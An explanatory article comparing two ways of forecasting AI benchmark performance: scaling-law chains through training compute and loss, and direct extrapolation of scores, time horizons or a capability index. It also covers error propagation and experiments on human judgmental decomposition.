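# Forecasting AI capabilities through a compute model or by extending the scores directly

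## What the two ways of forecasting AI capabilities are

Forecasting AI capabilities means predicting how well future AI systems will perform on tasks that somebody can grade. Forecasters mostly work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share of problems it gets right. Some forecasters model how performance depends on what goes into training, above all the amount of computation. Others extend the record of past scores into the future. Developers want such forecasts when planning training runs too expensive to repeat, and safety teams want them to estimate when models will acquire dangerous abilities.

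Suppose someone asks in December 2026 what the best model will score in a year on a benchmark where today's best model scores 35%.

### One question, two routes

A forecaster who works from inputs begins with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and projects how large the biggest training run will be in December 2027. The next thing to work out is the loss that such a run would reach. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is high when the model gave low probability to the words that actually came next, so lower is better. It falls smoothly as compute grows, along a curve that researchers call a scaling law:

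$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$C$ is training compute, and $E$ is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit $A$ and $\alpha$ to models they have already trained. The second term is a power law, so multiplying compute by a given factor always shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. With $\alpha = 0.15$, ten times the compute cuts that part by 29%. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on cleaning web text for training, uses a law of this kind with $\alpha$ restricted to between 0.05 and 0.60.

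The last step converts the loss $L$ into a score. Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so forecasters usually use the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. The score is $\sigma(k(L_0 - L))$, where $L_0$ is the loss at which a model gets half the problems right and $k$ sets the steepness.

In an example with invented numbers, the floor is 1.70, today's best loss is 1.90, $L_0$ is 1.88 and $k$ is 30, which gives today's score of 35%. Suppose compute grows 2.5 times over the year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give that figure for the yearly growth in newly added AI computing capacity, though the compute used in a single training run could grow faster or slower. The gap between the loss and the floor then shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.174, so the loss falls to 1.874 and the predicted score is 54%.

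The other forecaster extends the trend in scores without using compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is a latent capability factor, a summary of a model's general ability that statisticians can't observe directly but infer from its scores on many benchmarks. Since September 2024 the index of the best model has risen by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart and colleagues report, so adding a year's growth gives 188. Each benchmark has its own S-curve that converts the index into an expected score. If the curve for this benchmark passes 50% at an index of 180 and has a steepness of 0.1 per point, then 174 corresponds to today's 35% and 188 to 69%.

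A forecast can also start from Epoch's fitted line instead of the record-holder. The line stood near 169 in early December 2026, and adding 14 points gives 183, which corresponds to a score of 57%.

The benchmark's parameters are made up, so the gap between 54% and 69% is not evidence for either route. The example does show that the usual contrast between a long compute model and a simple trend line is too crude. Both forecasters used an intermediate quantity, loss for one and the index for the other, and only one of them had to consider compute.

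### Ability, difficulty and the time horizon

The S-curve turns up in nearly every method, so it is worth seeing where it comes from. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reason that a score should rise roughly in line with ability, except where the benchmark is far too hard (everyone gets 0%) or far too easy (everyone gets 100%). Smoothing the two corners gives a sigmoid. With $\theta_m$ for the ability of model $m$, $d_b$ for the difficulty of benchmark $b$ and $a_b$ for its steepness, their formula is

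$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(a_b(\theta_m - d_b)\big)$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve's steepness depends on how widely the problems vary in difficulty. If they are nearly identical, scores rise from low to high over a small range of ability. At the invented steepness of 0.1 per index point, going from 10% to 90% takes 44 points, or about three years at 14 points a year. Epoch AI notes in its explanation of the index that near either end of the curve, a wide range of abilities produces almost the same score.

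Some forecasters avoid percentages altogether and extend a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They paid skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and timed them, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted for each agent

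$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon. This is the same S-curve again, with one change: Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from the models' own scores, whereas Kwa and colleagues take it from human working time.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a human expert, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another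 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Steps and compute

Forecasts differ in how many fitted relations they chain together and, independently, in whether they include compute as a variable. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of forecast.

| | Compute is a variable | Compute is not a variable |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | training compute → accuracy | release date → score (or time horizon) |
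| **Several steps** | training compute → loss → accuracy | release date → latent capability factor → score |

For a one-step fit on compute, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy. As compute grows the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%, along a path that can bend first upwards and then downwards like the sigmoid. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They train their own models, but outsiders can fit the same kind of relation to other people's: *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) has a sigmoid in compute for scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, using closed models whose compute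 is known.

A structural compute chain predicts loss from compute, then accuracy from loss. The approach descends from forecasts of transformative AI made before 2023, which estimated how much compute such a system would need and when anyone could afford it. Developers have a more immediate reason to predict loss first, because small, cheap models often score near zero on a hard benchmark, which leaves no trend to extend, while their loss is already falling steadily. The intermediate measure can also be specific to the benchmark instead of loss on general text. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team used training compute to predict the probability that a model gives to the benchmark's correct answers, then used a sigmoid to predict accuracy from that probability.

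*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes two assumptions behind predicting accuracy from loss. The first is that average loss captures everything about a model that matters for its scores, which would be false if two models had equal loss but different skills. The second is that the relationship between loss and accuracy follows a logistic (sigmoid) curve.

The simplest forecast without compute is a curve fitted to the best scores by release date. Kwa and colleagues do this for time horizons, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the date, which implies a constant doubling time. This takes one step if the forecaster wants to know the horizon. Forecasting the chance of success on a particular 40-hour task takes a second step, in which the forecaster puts the predicted horizon into the S-curve that relates task length to the chance of success.

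Ho and colleagues' method, like the index forecast in the opening example, predicts a latent factor from the date, then scores from that factor. They estimate the factor from scores alone and use dates only when they extend the result. An observational scaling law, which uses models that others have already trained and released, usually relates such a factor to compute, so it belongs with the compute-based methods.

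How a method is classified can also depend on the question. Predicting accuracy from compute takes one step for a developer who has already fixed the size of the next training run. To forecast accuracy in December 2027, the same developer must first predict how much compute a run will use by then, which adds a step with its own errors.

### Two meanings of "direct"

Krajewski and colleagues call their compute-to-accuracy law "direct", in contrast to two-stage methods that predict loss first and then accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the word in the same sense. People who track public AI progress also speak of extrapolating scores directly when they fit a line to scores by release date, without using compute. Direct extrapolation covers both methods, since each fits the capability measure itself and extends the fit without modelling an intermediate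 quantity. Anyone weighing the evidence still has to distinguish a one-step compute fit from a trend that doesn't use compute.

Researchers might train a few dozen models with one recipe and test whether they can predict accuracy better directly from compute or by first predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Both methods use each model's compute, which the researchers know exactly. If the direct method predicts better, then predicting loss first did not help under those conditions. The experiment can't show whether release dates would have predicted accuracy better than compute, because neither method used them.

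The inference also fails in the other direction. A trend by release date combines the effects of everything that improved over the period, including bigger training runs, better algorithms, better data, and more computation spent while the model is answering. Even if such a trend holds for years, a developer would still not know whether to measure loss as an intermediate step in predicting its next model.

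### What forecasters need, and what they can answer

To fit a compute chain, a forecaster needs each model's training compute, its loss on some common text and its benchmark scores. A developer has all of these for its own models, but outsiders seldom do, because companies often keep the training compute of their leading models secret and rarely publish comparable losses. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) estimated the missing losses, which a developer would have measured, by putting each model's size and quantity of training text into a published scaling law.

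Release dates and scores, by contrast, are mostly public, but it is hard to find a measure that lasts. A single benchmark may be useful for only months before the best models approach its ceiling. Ho and colleagues get a longer series by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark have no score, but overlaps among the rest make it possible to put them all on a common scale. Measuring a time horizon instead requires expensive human data. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and the tasks have to get longer as the models improve. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

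Which data are worth collecting depends on the question. The opening question requires an unconditional forecast of the best model's score in a year, whatever happens in between. A forecaster can get this directly by extending the trend in scores by date, assuming that the mix of causes behind past progress continues at the same pace. A forecaster using a compute model has to predict both the amount of compute and how much more efficiently algorithms will use it. Forecasters often account for algorithmic progress with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficiently algorithms now use it than in a reference year.

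A developer about to train its next model has a narrower question. It knows the recipe and the budget, and wants to know how well the model will perform. To predict this, it can train a model ladder, a series of small models made by the same recipe at rising compute. Delphi, an open ladder, has twelve compute budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use it to test forecasts for hard benchmarks. They give small models part of a worked solution so that the models score above zero, and fit accuracy to compute and the amount of help together. Release dates are of little use here because a developer choosing between two sets of training data, for example, wants to know which will give the better model at the same compute on the same day.

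What-if questions call for a conditional forecast, which says what would happen if some input followed a stated path. Suppose a treaty froze the largest training run at its December 2026 size. In the invented compute chain, the loss would stay at 1.90 and the score at 35% unless the recipe improved. The index forecast would still give 69%, because it depends on the date and has no input for compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolation "doesn't account for the drivers of the trend".

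To answer such a question, a forecast needs compute in its equation, and it also needs to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. On a ladder, the recipe stays fixed while compute changes, so the fitted curve measures the effect of compute for that recipe. Among released models, compute and algorithms have improved together for years, so the effect of compute estimated from a fit across them can include gains that came from better algorithms. A forecaster who used that fit to judge the treaty would predict too large a slowdown.

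## Statistical theory of chained and direct forecasts

An error in an early step of a chained forecast carries through every later step to the final prediction. The size of the final error depends on the shape of the functions used in the later steps and on whether errors in different steps push the prediction in the same direction.

### Errors in multiplied factors

Suppose a forecaster estimates the effective compute of the largest training run in 2028 by multiplying three factors: the money the developer will spend, the FLOP a dollar will buy, and the efficiency of algorithms relative to today's. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the errors in the logarithms add. Let $s_i$ be the standard deviation of the error in factor $i$, in log10 units, and $\rho_{ij}$ the correlation between the errors in factors $i$ and $j$. The variance of the total is

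$$s^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + 2\rho_{12}s_1s_2 + 2\rho_{13}s_1s_3 + 2\rho_{23}s_2s_3$$

This is a case of the law of propagation of uncertainty in JCGM (2008), the international guide to reporting measurement uncertainty. The last three terms are the covariances, each counted twice.

Suppose three errors have standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in log10 units, which correspond to factors of about 2, 2.5 and 3.2. If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.09+0.16+0.25} = 0.71$, a factor of about 5. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the covariances add 0.47 to the variance and the standard deviation rises to 0.98, a factor of almost 10. Errors can also offset each other, for instance when forecasters know the combined gain from compute and algorithms better than they know how much each contributes. If the second and third errors correlate at −0.5 and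 the other pairs are uncorrelated, the total's standard deviation is 0.55.

People easily overlook the covariances. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors calibrated against the same standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. The total resistance of the ten in series is uncertain by 1 ohm, but someone who treated their errors as independent would report 0.32 ohm. The guide recommends making the shared influence a separate input. In the compute example, an investment slump would reduce both spending on training runs and hiring of researchers who improve algorithms, so the forecaster could model investment explicitly and let both factors depend on it.

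A forecast that extends the past growth of effective compute as a single series is exposed to the same unexpected changes in spending, hardware and algorithms as one that models the three factors separately. The 0.71 is therefore not caused by using three factors. A chained forecast does worse only if estimating its links separately introduces more error than estimating the whole.

### A sigmoid as the last link

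The link from loss to score bends, so the same error in loss matters more in some places than in others. For the sigmoid $\sigma(k(L_0-L))$, a small error $e_L$ in the predicted loss changes a predicted score $p$ by about

$$-k\,p(1-p)\,e_L$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

With $k = 20$ per unit of loss, an error of 0.03 in the loss forecast moves a predicted score of 50% by about 15 points, to 65% or 35%. The same error moves a predicted 95% by only 2 to 4 points, to about 97% or 91%. Whether it is more useful to improve the loss forecast or the curve from loss to score therefore depends on the predicted score. If the curve is off by 5 points for a typical model even when the loss is known exactly, the error in loss dominates at a predicted 50%, but the scatter around the curve matters more at 95%, where a better loss forecast would hardly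 help.

van Adrichem and colleagues ran into the steep part of the curve on the Delphi ladder. They predicted accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, by way of bits-per-byte, a form of loss measured on the worked solutions. To pin down the second link they added eleven stronger models from outside the ladder, and the sigmoid then fitted well. But when they held out several of the larger Delphi models, the compute-to-loss curve missed slightly, and the accuracy forecasts missed badly because the largest model sat near the steepest point. Krajewski and colleagues likewise blame the errors of their two-stage forecasts on the second stage magnifying mistakes made in the first.

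### What measuring the intermediate saves

So far the intermediate looks like a liability. It can also make an estimate more precise, as the statistician David Cox showed in 1960 for a simple chain. Let $x$ be the logarithm of compute, $z$ the improvement in loss and $y$ the score on a scale that straightens out the sigmoid, with

$$z = ax + \varepsilon_1, \qquad y = bz + \varepsilon_2$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent noise. One more unit of $x$ raises $y$ by $ab$. A forecaster can estimate that number directly, by regressing $y$ on $x$, or can estimate $a$ and $b$ separately and multiply them. Pearl (2018), in *What is Gained from Past Learning*, adapts Cox's analysis, which gives these variances for a large number $n$ of observations:

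$$\text{direct: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_2) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_1)}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(x)} \qquad \text{chain: } \frac{R_a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_2) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_1)}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

$R_a^2$ is the share of the variation in loss that compute explains. Since it is at most 1, the chain's variance is never larger than the direct regression's. Models with equal compute but different losses help show how scores respond to loss, and the direct regression does not use that information.

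Chaining can reduce variance substantially when both links are noisy. If each link explains half the variation in its outcome, the direct estimate has 1.5 times the chain's variance. On a model ladder, though, compute explains nearly all the variation in loss. If $R_a^2$ is 0.99 and loss explains 80% of the variation in scores, the direct estimate's variance is only 1% larger than the chain's. Measuring loss therefore reduces variance very little in this case, provided both methods use the same models.

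Extra data on one link reduces the variance of the chained forecast. Pearl is mainly interested in borrowing observations from another setting for whichever link the two settings share. If the forecaster in the last example can find five times as many models for the link from loss to score, the direct estimate has more than four times the chain's variance. Models trained by others can supply such data even if their training recipes differed, as long as the same loss corresponds to the same score.

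These results assume that compute affects scores only through loss. Pearl shows that if the forecaster also allows for a separate direct effect $c$, the estimated total $c + ab$ exactly equals the direct regression's estimate in any sample, as long as all three coefficients come from the same data. Measuring loss without ruling out the direct effect therefore doesn't improve precision. The same holds with many intermediates, such as losses on dozens of kinds of text. For that case, *Estimation and inference for the indirect effect in high-dimensional linear mediation models* (2019) proves that a chained estimate that leaves out the direct effect has equal or lower variance than the direct estimate in large samples, but requires strong scientific grounds for leaving it out.

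### The cost of a wrong link

Medical statisticians face this problem when they judge a drug by an early marker instead of waiting for the patient's outcome. The assumption they need, called statistical surrogacy, is that knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome once the marker and the patient's initial characteristics are known. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) proves that imposing this assumption never raises the variance of the estimated effect in large samples if it is true, and derives the bias if it is false. The paper mentions aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that won accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two late-stage trials disagreed on whether patients benefited.

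The counterpart in AI forecasting is the assumption that loss captures everything relevant to a model's scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a 2023 counterexample in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially in task performance.

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) tests whether forecasters can detect when an intermediate misses part of the effect, using simulated experiments and real data from online retail and advertising. In the simulations, estimating through a valid intermediate makes estimates much more precise, but when the intermediate misses part of the effect, 95% confidence intervals can contain the truth far less often than they should. In data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, the chained estimate was off by about 25%, and its intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A diagnostic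 that compared the chained estimate with a more robust one detected the violation in just 11% of random splits of that data, though it did detect the violation in an advertising dataset of 14 million users. AI forecasters usually have only tens or hundreds of models, so passing such a test is weak evidence that their intermediate is valid.

Economists face a similar choice when forecasting several periods ahead. An iterated forecast fits a model for next month and applies it repeatedly, whereas a direct forecast relates today's data to the value a year from now. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2004), in *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods*, describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. If the one-month model is correct, iterating it uses the data more efficiently. If the model leaves out relevant past months, the direct forecast's mean squared error is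 at least as low with unlimited data, because the direct method minimizes error at the horizon being forecast. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, add that the direct method loses efficiency because its outcomes overlap in time, and that neither method is better in general. In both papers, iterated forecasts did better on most of the US economic series tested.

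Repeating a forecast step can magnify a small estimation error. If 90% of a disturbance survives each month, 28% of it remains after a year, but a forecaster who estimates the monthly figure at 95% would expect 54% to remain. The same five-point error hardly matters if the true figure is 50%, because almost nothing remains after a year at either 50% or 55%. Green, Day and colleagues (2025) derive the general form in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, where the variance from estimating one step is multiplied by a factor that depends on how sensitive the composed model is to its parameters.

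They also qualify the usual claim that chained forecasts have more bias and less variance. Composing two curved relations can produce shapes that a direct model of the same size can't represent. In their test with very small neural networks on electricity-transformer data, they trained the chained model on the error of its final prediction, as a direct model is trained. It had lower average error than the direct model, but its error varied more between training runs.

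AI forecasters can do the same. Substituting the power law for loss into the sigmoid for scores gives

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(u - \frac{v}{C^{\alpha}}\right)$$

with $u = k(L_0 - E)$ and $v = kA$. A forecaster can fit these three parameters to compute and scores without measuring loss at all. This is a one-step fit whose shape comes from a structural theory. If it beats the ordinary two-step version, the shape of the chain was sound and the trouble lay in estimating its parts separately.

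### Good fits that combine badly

Even a chain with correct links can give a biased average if the forecaster passes only a best guess through it. Suppose the best guess for the loss implies a score of 5%, but the true loss is equally likely to be 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower. With $k = 20$, those two losses give scores of 0.7% and 28%, which average 14%. Near the top of the curve, the average is lower than the best guess, so a best guess of 95% becomes an average of 86%. At 50%, the two errors cancel. Multiplying uncertain factors also causes bias. If the log errors in the compute example are normal with a standard deviation of 0.71, mean effective compute is 3.8 times the median. A forecaster who wants a median can still use the median input, because a curve that only rises or only falls maps the median input to the median output. For a mean or an interval, it is safer to draw many possible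 values of each input and run each set through the whole chain.

A chained forecast can fit well at each link and still get the overall effect wrong. Chen constructs a case with a treatment $T$, an unobserved influence $U$ unrelated to it, an intermediate $S = T + U$ and an outcome $Y = S + U$. Here $T$ can stand for compute, $U$ for the quality of the training data, $S$ for improvement in loss and $Y$ for the score on an unbounded scale. Compute affects the score only through loss, but better data also raises the score directly.

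If $T$ and $U$ have equal variance, regressing $S$ on $T$ gives a slope of 1. Regressing $Y$ on $S$ gives a slope of 1.5 and explains 90% of the variation. The product of the slopes implies that a unit of compute adds 1.5 to the score, but the true figure is 1, which is also the slope from regressing $Y$ directly on $T$. A ladder mostly removes this problem because its recipe is fixed. The problem could be serious among released models, where the direct regression may also be biased because developers with more compute may have better data.

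### When a chain should do better

A forecaster can check four conditions before preferring a chain to a direct fit.

1. The intermediate is measurable with little error. The forecaster can measure it again with other random seeds, prompts or held-out texts, and convert the differences into points of score with $k\,p(1-p)$. When van Adrichem and colleagues measured bits-per-byte on ten Delphi models, their results differed from earlier published ones by 0.84% on average and 2.09% at worst. A discrepancy of 2.09% in a loss of 1.9 is 0.04, enough at $k = 20$ to move a predicted 50% by nearly 20 points. A constant offset does no harm if both links use the same measurements, but it matters when a forecaster takes the two links from different laboratories. In simulations by Green and colleagues, heavy measurement noise tended to favor the direct method.

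2. Each link has more usable data than the whole. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both links only to the smaller Delphi models, the chain predicted almost zero accuracy for the largest one and missed by 16 to 24 points. The small models' scores were nearly all close to zero, so the second link had no more to go on than a direct fit. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a chain that worked. It has a separate compute-to-loss curve for each of 17 tasks in each series of models, but pools the series to fit one loss-to-accuracy sigmoid per task. For a model trained with $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP it predicted an overall score of 0.384, and the model scored 0.387. Developers at the frontier have less chance to borrow data in this way, because no stronger public models exist to show what happens at lower losses.

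3. The links hold outside the range used to fit them. A forecaster can leave out the largest models, refit each link and see whether it predicts them. It also helps to check whether compute or the choice of training data still predicts scores among models with equal loss. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relation between losses on different datasets usually follows a shifted power law, but that the training data determines which one. A link fitted to models trained on one corpus may therefore fail for the next corpus even if it fits the old models perfectly.

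4. Errors in the links don't reinforce each other. For each held-out model, the forecaster can compare two residuals: how far the loss was from its prediction, and how far the score was from the value the sigmoid gives for the actual loss. Trouble arises when models with unexpectedly high loss also score worse than that loss implies. With the earlier figures, a loss error of 0.03 and a further 5 points of scatter around the sigmoid, a predicted 50% has a standard error of about 16 points if the two are unrelated. It rises to 18 if they reinforce each other with a correlation of 0.5 in size, and falls to 13 if they offset each other equally strongly. Ten held-out models pin down such a correlation only to within about 0.3 either way, so a forecaster with so few should try several values instead of assuming zero.

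## Experiments on people who break an estimate into parts

Breaking an estimate into parts helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested this by asking some people to estimate a quantity directly and others to estimate several parts, which are then multiplied.

### Tobacco, trousers and Argentine immigrants

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 business-school students up to five questions with known answers, such as how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970. About half, chosen at random, answered directly. For the Polaroid question, the others estimated the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used, and the share of film that was color.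 The error for each answer was the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have an error of 5, and a perfect answer has an error of 1.

In 13 comparisons across three sets of students, working from parts gave a lower median error than answering directly in 11, the same error in one and a slightly higher error in one. It helped most on questions the students knew least about. When asked how much tobacco the country produced, 64% of those who answered directly were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who worked from parts. The size of the gain was unstable, though. On the tobacco question it was almost fiftyfold in the first set of students and 1.6-fold in the third, after changes to the instructions, wording and order of questions.

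MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that the gains came from questions whose answers are huge numbers that people have no feel for. They reanalysed the 1975 data and a similar study from 1988. For six such questions in the 1988 study, decomposition cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller, more familiar quantities, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

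They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a university newspaper. These people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, with the following average errors (geometric means).

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error, direct | Error, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
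| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
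| World wheat harvest, bushels per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition made estimates more accurate for five of the six large quantities, and the improvement was statistically significant for three. MacGregor and Armstrong call the overall gain "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy", but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other and taking the median of the six differences. Dividing the ratios instead gives a typical gain of about fourfold. Decomposition made estimates less accurate for three of the four small quantities, although only the result for Argentine immigrants was statistically significant.

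Direct guesses at large numbers were often far too low. Three-quarters of the people who directly guessed the number of car accidents put it at 1.5 million or less, when the true number was about 16 times that. Language models have a similar tendency. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 estimation questions and found that every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other near two million. Breaking a huge number into parts of a more familiar size can avoid this problem.

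On the immigrants question, people who worked from parts did almost ten times worse than people who guessed the total directly. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, a range that contains the true figure of 2,800. The middle half of the estimates built from parts ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. MacGregor and Armstrong explain that people disagreed about each part as much as others disagreed about the total, so the method replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. The errors in the parts were also correlated. If each part is as uncertain as the total, it takes four parts with independent errors to double the spread on a logarithmic scale, but only two if the errors all go the same way.

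The wheat question went well because people did agree more about the parts than about the total.

### Parts that only feel easier

In *Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), participants gave five points of a probability distribution for each almanac quantity, including the values they thought the truth had a 1% and a 99% chance of falling below. Some assessed the quantity directly, some assessed parts chosen by the experimenters, and some chose their own parts. Neither kind of decomposition significantly changed the accuracy of the median estimates or the calibration of the distributions, meaning how well the stated probabilities matched how often the truth fell in each range.

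Decomposition changed the direction of the errors. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and the true value often exceeded people's 99th percentile. Estimates built from parts tended to be too high, and many true values fell below the bottom of people's ranges. In MacGregor and Armstrong's data, at least three-quarters of the estimates from parts were also too high for both wheat and athletic shoes. Multiplying the parts compounds any bias they share. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

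MacGregor and Armstrong report that participants in the 1993 study said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, so relying on a feeling of ease is risky. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends decomposition only when people can estimate the parts "more accurately or more confidently" than the target. The 1993 result supports the accuracy condition better than the confidence condition.

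The review also recommends making several estimates or decompositions and combining the results. This helps only to the extent that their errors differ. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged thirty answers from the same model, the error fell by a median of 1.7%, because about 90% of the variance in the errors came from mistakes the model repeated each time it answered the same question. Several AI forecasts that all rely on the same estimate of compute growth would have a similar problem.

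### Scenarios and stages

Forecasters can also split a question into scenarios. If exactly one of the scenarios $B_1, \dots, B_n$ will happen, the probability of an event $A$ is

$$P(A) = \sum_i P(B_i)\,P(A \mid B_i)$$

The theory of this method goes back to Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), who studied how random errors in the component estimates affect the final probability. Suppose a direct estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the forecaster instead makes an estimate for each of four equally likely scenarios, with independent standard errors of 10 points, the average has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it stays at 10. Errors in the probabilities assigned to the scenarios add further error, especially when $A$ is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. The right number of scenarios is therefore not obvious. *Choosing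 the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (Andradottir and Bier, 1997) analyses how that number affects precision.

Multiplying the parts of an estimate accumulates their errors, whereas averaging across scenarios reduces independent errors. Forecasts that multiply many probabilities are disputed. Before the 2016 US election, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. The product is less than 2%, and Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, called this reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy.

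His main complaint, which Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that each stage's probability must assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that the forecaster doubted at the start. By the time Trump had passed four, prediction markets gave him 74%, while Silver's original numbers implied 25%. People are also reluctant to assign probabilities above 90%, so adding stages lowers the product regardless of the true probability. Some of the listed stages may also be unnecessary.

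Defenders of the method correctly reply that multiplying conditional probabilities can't be a fallacy, because it follows from a theorem. Any bias must therefore come from the numbers people put in, but small biases in those numbers can change the result substantially. Six stages at 80% each give 26%, and lowering each to 70% gives 12%. Similarly, someone who lists many separate ways for an event to happen and slightly overestimates the probability of each can inflate the total.

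There is hardly any data on whether the probabilities forecasters get by multiplying are too low on average. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum review, found only weak evidence either way for yes/no questions and proposed a small experiment in which four people would make about 70 forecasts in under six hours. The Trump case is a single example. The objection applies to a forecast that multiplies the probabilities that investment continues, chip supply grows and algorithms improve, on the assumption that dangerous AI requires all three. It applies less to a compute chain, which mostly multiplies quantities such as spending and FLOP per dollar, because an estimate of a quantity can be too high as easily as too low.

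### Tests on real forecasting questions

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2019 experiment in which 96 people forecast whether Theresa May would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court tournament in the next 30 days. Participants first gave a direct probability for each event. They then estimated the person's chance of success and the lowest chance of success at which that person would go ahead.

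The researchers combined the two answers with four formulas. One predicted action whenever the first number exceeded the second, and it did worse than the direct forecasts. The other three did better than the direct forecasts, partly because they gave more moderate probabilities. One of them can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, which protects a poor forecaster from confident mistakes. All three tended to help the worst forecasters and hurt the best. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than a constant answer of 50% would have. The experiment is weak evidence about decomposition in general because all 96 people forecast the same three outcomes.

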